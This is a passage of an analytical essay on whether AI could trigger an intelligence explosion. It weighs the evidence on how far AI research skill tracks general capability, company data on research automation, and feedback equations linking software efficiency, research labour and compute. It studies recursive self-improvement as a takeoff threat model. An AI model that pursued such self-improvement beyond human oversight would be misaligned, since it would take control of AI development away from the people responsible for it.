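The starting model also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The Qwen model, unlike the Gemma model, had not already been through instruction tuning, so it may have had more to gain from learning how to answer.

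Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because training changes which strategies a model chooses. In their idealised model, training keeps the strategies that the practice problems reward most and drops the rest, without changing the relative frequency of those that remain. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training rewards A and B. Afterwards it uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never, but it has learned no new strategy. Its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% on a different task that only A can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only C can solve.

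Their evidence partly fits this account. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new or merely rare in the original model, since a strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

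If training mostly changes which existing strategies a model prefers, the gains will eventually run out. In most of the comparisons, particularly in mathematics, the trained models solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. There were exceptions, such as a planning task called BoxNet, where training raised Qwen's success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

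Two more studies found that training a model on one skill can improve others, with some complications. In *ROSS* (2026), retraining a 35-billion-parameter model on mathematics improved its scores on every coding and instruction-following test in the comparison. Retraining it on code raised its mathematics average by less than one point and lowered its score on one of the three competitions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides it. Students that practised only on coding or science questions usually got better at mathematics too, but the choice of teacher made more difference than the choice of subject. The students were probably picking up some of the teacher's mathematical ability through its guidance on other subjects, rather than improving through the practice itself.

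These experiments rule out both of Epoch AI's worlds in their pure form. Practice in one subject often helps with others, which wouldn't happen if abilities were fully independent. But how much it helps depends on the subject, the method and the starting model, which a single underlying ability wouldn't explain.

### Who can pull the lever?

Compute may still be a lever for developers, whether it raises one ability or thousands. But for an intelligence explosion, a system's own ability has to raise the ability of its successor. Developers get more compute by buying chips and electricity, which a model doesn't acquire by scoring higher on tests.

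It could acquire them indirectly, by earning money that its developer spends on compute. Schooling is a human example of such a loop, because able children tend to stay in school longer. In Ritchie and colleagues' data, a child who scored one standard deviation above average at 11 got 0.43 standard deviations more schooling. In the model most favourable to g, each standard deviation of schooling then raised later g by 0.15. An initial advantage of one standard deviation therefore added only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.15) to later g through extra schooling, which is far too little for the loop to sustain itself.

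For AI, suppose doubling compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and every 10 points bring in 40% more money, all of which the developer spends on compute. A first gain of 10 points leads to another 4.9, then 2.4, and so on, for a total of about 19. If every 10 points doubled the money instead, each round would add another 10. The outcome depends on how customers and investors respond to a better model and how quickly manufacturers can supply chips.

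A system could improve its successor more directly by finding a better training method, which would raise scores without more chips. To do that, it would need to be good at AI research.

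## Does skill at AI research belong to the general factor?

We can divide AI research into five kinds of work, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

| Part of research | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Implementing | Writing the code that trains a model and getting it to run |
| Optimising | Making that code faster, or the trained model more accurate |
| Choosing experiments | Deciding whether to try more data or a different design next |
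| Interpreting results | Working out whether an improvement is real or due to chance |
| Judging questions | Deciding which problem is worth months of work |

If all five skills belong to the general factor, a model with a higher score on an index like the ECI should also be better at building its successor. If only implementing and optimising belong to it, a model could lead every index and still need people to tell it what to work on.

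### What the tests measure

Most tests of research skill cover implementing and optimising. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In PostTrainBench, an agent trains small language models to answer questions better. Two other well-known measures are PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces published machine-learning papers, and METR's time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks.

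In a typical Kaggle competition, entrants receive examples with known answers, such as medical images and their diagnoses. They train a model on these and submit its predictions for other examples, whose answers the organisers keep secret. MLE-bench gives an agent the same task and compares its score with the human leaderboard. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model's score on a question-answering test. The agent has to prepare training examples, train the model, check the result and try again.

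In all of these tests, someone else has chosen the goal and how to score it, so the score doesn't depend on whether the question was worth asking. An agent still has to choose experiments and interpret the results, and if it misreads them it will waste the time it has left. But the final score combines these skills with the ability to write working code, so a low score doesn't show which skill was missing.

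### Is there a published loading?

There doesn't seem to be an adequate published analysis. The factor studies by Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer, Haznitrama and colleagues, and Zhu don't include any of these five measures.

METR's time horizons appear in Epoch AI's table of correlations between benchmarks. The benchmarks in that table have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for time horizons in its summary. The ECI uses these benchmarks as inputs, which raises the correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and Epoch AI did not control for release date.

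Ho and colleagues' test of capability scores against time horizons is more useful, and its R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. But they didn't remove the effect of date either, and it could be large. If time horizons and the ECI both correlated with date at 0.85, as GPQA Diamond did in Krakauer's data, removing that effect would leave a correlation of

(0.92 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.71

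Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's component analysis also involve work close to AI research. In WeirdML, a model writes machine-learning code for unusual datasets, and in GSO-Bench it makes existing software run faster. WeirdML has a weight of 0.26 in the first component, and GSO-Bench has a weight of 0.22. If the analysis used standardised scores from 18 benchmarks, the component's eigenvalue would be about 9, and the two benchmarks' correlations with the component would be about 0.78 and 0.66. These figures are rough because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores and did not control for date. Neither benchmark covers much of AI research beyond implementing and optimising code.

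### What a loading of 0.7 would mean

A loading of about 0.7 is therefore a reasonable guess for the practical parts of research. The general factor would then account for 49% of the variance in research scores (0.7²), leaving 51% for research-specific skill and random error. If random error made up 20% of the variance, research-specific skill would account for the other 31%.

Suppose model A is one standard deviation above model B on the general factor. The table shows how often A would also get the higher research score, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

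| Loading of the research test | Variance the factor accounts for | Chance that A beats B at research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 93% |

With a loading of 0.7, the model with the better general score would be the worse researcher about one time in four.

### Do research skills rise with the index?

Trends provide another kind of evidence, most of it from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes two tests of research skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) showed how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help, and a November follow-up with the same title has newer figures. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, analyses the September data.

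| Measure | Who measured it, and how | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | Epoch AI, from results on many benchmarks | 150 to 167, August 2025 to September 2026 (about 16 points a year) |
| Speed-up of training code | Anthropic, with the same automatic test for every new model | About 3× to 52×, May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Model's next step judged better than a researcher's | Anthropic, with Claude as the judge | 51% to 64%, November 2025 to April 2026 |
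| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, with its own models making the ratings | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 |
| Unaided success on tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI, from its researchers' use of agents | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 |
| Length of task at 80% success | Naam, from OpenAI's chart | Flat at about 15 minutes, January to July 2026 |

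In the speed-up test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is almost entirely optimisation, and the speed-up has risen from 3× to 52×. But we can't compare that rise with 16 points on the ECI, because the two scales have no common unit. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was.

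The next-step test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. The test is more useful for comparing models, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

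The 26% comes from a September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude "leads" this work under human supervision. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows models collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none of them fully autonomously. The share can also rise because staff give Claude more work, so it reflects how the company uses Claude as well as Claude's skill.

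All these measures except Naam's rose along with the ECI. We would expect this if research skill belonged to the general factor, but also if developers had improved research skill separately during the same months.

### A flat horizon and a doubled success rate

Naam's flat line seems to contradict OpenAI's report that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Naam estimated that, over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and July was no better than the average. Naam's later analysis, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data up to October and put that length at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. The equivalent at Google was nine minutes.

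Both findings can be right, because they describe different parts of the same curve. OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length. If we take the middle of each range and assume that success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of task length rises, we can estimate the horizons at 50% and 80% success.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
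| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The agents became much more likely to finish a long task but hardly more reliable on short ones. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% estimates lie well outside the range of the data, though the October figure is close to Naam's. The choice of 50% or 80% therefore determines whether research skill seems to have grown quickly or hardly at all.

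The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the general index, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 9.6 points over seven months. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so horizons should have grown almost fourfold in that time. But on OpenAI's real research tasks, the estimated horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and only 1.3-fold at 80%.

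So research skill may be growing more slowly than we would expect from the index. But OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and they may have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. Progress would look faster than it was if the researchers instead learned to delegate only tasks that suited the agents.

Naam also emphasises that time horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the horizon he found at OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that METR times programmers who are skilled but not expert in the particular task, and experts may be up to ten times as fast. If they were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three. The gap is important for forecasts, but it is not evidence against a high loading. If every model's horizon on real research were exactly a thirty-third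 of its horizon on METR's tasks, the logarithms of the two would still correlate perfectly.

### Success by kind of work

OpenAI's figures also show large differences between kinds of research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

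Some of the lowest rates are for engineering, and analysis is in the middle, which doesn't fit the common view that AI is good at engineering and weak at everything else. But the tasks may differ in length and difficulty, and analysing a finished experiment is probably easier than deciding which experiment to run.

The data contain little about those decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Researchers increasingly used agents in every phase between January and August, but rarely for high-level planning.

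### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on the parts of research that benchmarks leave out. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data that differ from the data it usually handles. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for model use plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

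The agents did all the engineering that the research required. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to repair only one bug in the surrounding software. Of the study's co-authors, 11 had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The main problem was the agents' judgement. They started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped the most ambitious ones after tests on small or artificial datasets that couldn't have shown whether they were right. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside its model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work.

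AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviewers may also have been poor judges. They rejected nearly every draft, and because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

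Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem isn't specific to Claude. But two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

### Is judgement a separate ability?

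Failure at open-ended research doesn't show that judgement lies outside the general factor. A factor describes which models do better than others, and we learn almost nothing about that from a task that two models both fail. Judgement may depend on the same general ability as coding but be harder, in which case models with higher general scores should eventually succeed. It may instead depend on something that developers have to improve separately.

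An experiment at Anthropic had a very different result from Kirgis and colleagues'. According to Anthropic, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

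The agents can therefore choose good experiments when a score quickly shows them which ones worked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, similarly thinks AI research is surprisingly like the kinds of mathematics that models are now best at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. That is plausible for making training code faster, since every attempt produces a number, but less so for the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, where the agents couldn't reliably tell whether they were making progress.

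Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model could contribute a lot to its successor without being able to choose important questions. But even if judgement is less necessary, that doesn't show it belongs to the general factor.

More recent evidence suggests that people still provide most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, researchers working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on later stages of training and on safety still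 credited people with every idea they named.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It concluded, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

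### A dataset that would settle it

The evidence so far compares a few leading models with people or with their own predecessors. To estimate loadings, researchers would need scores for many models on the same research tasks. A suitable dataset would have these features:

- **Models.** At least 40 models from many developers, all released within about a year, with the release date and training compute of each.
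- **Research tasks.** At least six tasks for each of the five parts of research, which no model could have seen in training.
- **General index.** A separate set of benchmarks without any coding or research tasks, so that the index and the research scores have no questions in common.
- **Conditions.** The same tools, time and computing budget for every model, with several attempts at each task to measure random error.

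Existing benchmarks could supply many of the tasks for implementing and optimising. To test how well models choose experiments, researchers could adapt Anthropic's next-step test by selecting moments at random and using human experts as judges. To test how well models interpret results, they could give them data with deliberate faults, such as a gain caused by test answers leaking into the training data. To test how well models judge questions, they could ask them to rank research proposals whose outcomes are known but unpublished. Experts could then grade the rankings without knowing which model produced each one.

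Researchers would then measure how strongly each part correlates with the general index after removing the effects of date and compute. They would also check whether the five parts still correlate with one another after removing the general factor. If they do, there is a separate research factor, and a model's results on some research tasks would predict its results on others better than the general index alone.

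Even 40 models would leave considerable uncertainty. A correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.83, which would narrow to about 0.58 to 0.79 with 100 models. Full research projects would also be expensive. If each of 40 models worked on six questions with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the credit alone would cost up to $720,000, and experts would have to review 240 papers. Short tests of judgement are therefore more practical, with a few full projects to check whether models that do well on the tests also produce better research.

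## Can effective compute or software efficiency stand in for intelligence?

Most quantitative forecasts of an intelligence explosion use computation rather than a measure of intelligence. Computation has a unit and a natural zero, which factor scores lack, so ratios between amounts of it are meaningful. For example, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is twice as large as one of 10²⁵. Chalmers's proportionality thesis depends on ratios like this.

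Counting operations alone would leave out better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters therefore use effective compute:

E = A × C

C is physical computation. A is software efficiency, the computation a reference algorithm needs to reach a given performance divided by the computation the algorithm being measured needs. If a new algorithm needs a tenth as much as the reference, A is 10, and a run of 10²⁴ operations has the same effective compute as a run of 10²⁵ operations with the reference algorithm.

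Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, based an influential forecast on effective compute. In his model, the effective compute used to train an AI system determines its capabilities, and more capable systems can automate a larger share of cognitive tasks, including those in AI research. Automation attracts investment and speeds up research, which increases effective compute further. Davidson asks how much more effective compute it takes to go from a system that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to one that could automate all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of his forecast, he expected this step to take about three years.

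### The feedback equation

Software could feed on itself faster than hardware, because nobody has to build a factory to use a better algorithm. Economists describe progress of this kind with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × L^a

L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent a is the benefit of adding researchers, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

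growth rate = k × L^a / A^b

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive b, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI systems can do all the research, and doubling A halves the compute needed to run each one. A fixed stock of chips can then run twice as many of them, so L is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b).

So growth accelerates if a is greater than b, that is, if the ratio r = a/b is greater than 1. (This r is not a correlation coefficient.) If a − b = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

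| a − b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Real software can't improve without limit, so the equation must eventually fail. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the distance to that limit as a separate parameter.

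The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. For example, r is 1.5 when a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and 2 when a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The doublings shorten at the same rate because a − b is 0.2 in both cases.

### Estimates of r

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Researchers can estimate it from two growth rates. If research labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the benefit of extra researchers must offset the increasing difficulty of improving efficiency, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour.

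Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Taking natural logarithms of the unrounded figures gives continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divided efficiency growth in several areas of software by the growth in research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, analysed computer chess. Davidson and Houlden analysed computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, analysed both computer vision and language models.

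| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

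Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Even the chess estimate is only about one standard error below 1. The estimates are also not all independent, since those by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden both drew heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models badly specified, and argue that targeted experiments would be more useful than further estimates from historical data.

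These figures are an advance on Chalmers's example of Turing, because they measure how much improvement a given amount of research has produced. But most of that research was done by humans, in years when companies were also buying far more computing power. In the equation, all the progress comes from researchers, though some of it may have depended on the added computing power.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

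AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers share the chips that a thousand people used, most of them may be left waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

Suppose research output depends equally on labour and compute, and compute stays at 1. The table shows output for three values of the elasticity, σ.

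| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Adding researchers raises output only up to a ceiling if the inputs are complements (σ below 1), but without limit if they are substitutes (σ above 1).

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the feedback equation. With σ above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. With σ equal to 1, only labour's share of the work feeds back, so if labour and compute matter equally, r has to exceed 2, which is above every central estimate in the table of r. With σ below 1, b would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

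They estimated σ from how much compute per employee four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) used as wages changed relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to that price and companies use twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2. The data covered 2014 to 2024 but contained only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

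| How the model treats compute | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate makes labour and compute good substitutes, so a software-only explosion looks possible. The second makes them almost perfect complements, so it doesn't. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

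The results differ because experiments can become more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. The first version is right if small experiments are good enough whatever the size of the final model, and the second is right if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

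The second estimate also depends heavily on an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In their data, each company can therefore run the same number of full-size experiments every year, however much compute each one takes. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't change either estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

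Better researchers might escape the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this possibility as a multiplier. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but one that kept rising as AI improved would weaken the bottleneck. So the disagreement over compute is partly about whether AI systems will be much better than people at judging which small-scale results will hold at full size.

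### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the ECI to measure capability. It starts from an r of about 1, since efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. At that value, the loop sustains an acceleration only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort.

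Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. Each point has to raise research effort by about 15% for 4.5 points to double it.

The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48% rather than 100%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

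They conclude that AI progress is not yet in self-sustaining acceleration, though the effect of each point has probably been rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also judges that AI's contribution to research is still below the threshold but likely approaching it.

That conclusion is sensitive to r. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models (1.89), the threshold falls from 15% to about 8% per point, so the 9% would be enough. With the twofold gain, the loop would fall short even at this value of r.

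The scale of the ECI cancels out in this calculation. If Epoch AI doubled every gap between models, a doubling of efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would correspond to half as much research effort, so the answer would be the same. An estimate of feedback therefore doesn't need a natural unit of intelligence, as long as both steps use the same scale. The estimate also assumes that the score determines research ability, so that 4.5 points from a better algorithm help research as much as 4.5 points from any other source.

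### Is software efficiency one number?

Estimates of r depend on how fast efficiency grows, and published growth figures differ widely. The last column of the table shows the r each figure would imply if research staff grew at Tadepalli's rate.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for a fixed level of text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 2.7× | 1.2 |
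| Compute to run a model with a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 1.4 |
| Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6× (1× to 50×) | 2.1 (0 to 4.5) |
| Training compute to match a level that another model has already reached | 16× to 60× | 3.2 to 4.8 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models to get the first figure, which people usually round to 3×. That figure covers only pretraining. Capability scores also reflect instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and other later training, so the third figure counts more kinds of improvement. Estimates for the whole training process also differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5× a year and another of 10×.

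The highest range measures how quickly followers catch up. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, often knows roughly how to reach it, and can train on answers from the stronger model. A company at the frontier has none of these advantages, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast a system could improve on the best existing model, as an intelligence explosion requires.

The second figure matters most for the step in which L becomes proportional to A, because the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running a model, not the cost of training it. An algorithm that halves the training cost may leave the running cost unchanged and so give the company no extra researchers. Tadepalli therefore bases his estimate mainly on running costs, although his figure for them comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period. He calculates that learning the true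 growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all his other inputs together.

Efficiency gains also have no clear size for tasks that used to be impossible. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold gain in image classification, but they warn that when a capability first appears, older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to match it. The efficiency gain would then be enormous but not very meaningful.

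### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula E = A × C treats efficiency and computation as separate, so a better algorithm should save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of up to 29 million parameters. Some were transformers and others were LSTMs, a kind of network that was common for language before transformers appeared in 2017.

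The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run. Most of the later improvements tested, such as newer ways of normalising signals within the network, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

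Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023. Their total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, which breaks down roughly as follows:

352 (from LSTMs to early transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else)

The first two gains depend on scale and together account for 88% of the progress, measured in logarithms. The remaining 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is only about 9% a year, which would imply an r of 0.1.

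Measured efficiency can therefore grow just because a company uses more compute. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Even if nobody has a new idea, A rises eightfold for a company that goes from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, while it stays the same for one that remains at 10²¹. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example with a series of increasingly large transformers that use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

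A software-only explosion holds physical compute fixed, so it couldn't rely on gains that come from scaling up. Past growth in A may therefore greatly overstate what automated researchers could achieve without more chips. Scale-dependent gains also make it harder for these researchers to save compute by running small experiments, since an idea that works very well at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

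There are two reasons not to treat the 9% as a forecast. First, the experiments were small, and the 3,360-fold gain comes from extending their trends to much larger training runs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered scale-dependent gains in their own data and found them negligible, although historical records are weaker evidence on this than controlled experiments. Second, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the scale those chips allow.

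### Where general ability comes back

Neither A nor C refers to intelligence, but the forecasts must also link effective compute to research. In Davidson's model, a single number E determines what share of tasks a system can do. Each task in effect has a threshold, and a system can do every task whose threshold it has passed. The ECI formula similarly compares one capability value with the difficulty of each benchmark. *GATE*, a later model of AI and the economy, also maps effective compute to task automation.

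Two systems with the same E would then be equally good at AI research, even if one had trained mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on fiction. That is false in extreme cases. It may be a fair approximation if developers keep training their models on a similar mixture of subjects, since more compute has tended to raise many scores together. But it is still an assumption about general ability, and measuring compute precisely doesn't make it more likely to be true.

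The assumption that L is proportional to A has a similar problem, because it lets more copies make up for a missing skill. Tadepalli points out that in the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He splits research labour into two quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, and if only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

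His simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. Efficiency grows fast enough in 56% of them, the share of tasks grows fast enough in 85%, and both do in 49%. He stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

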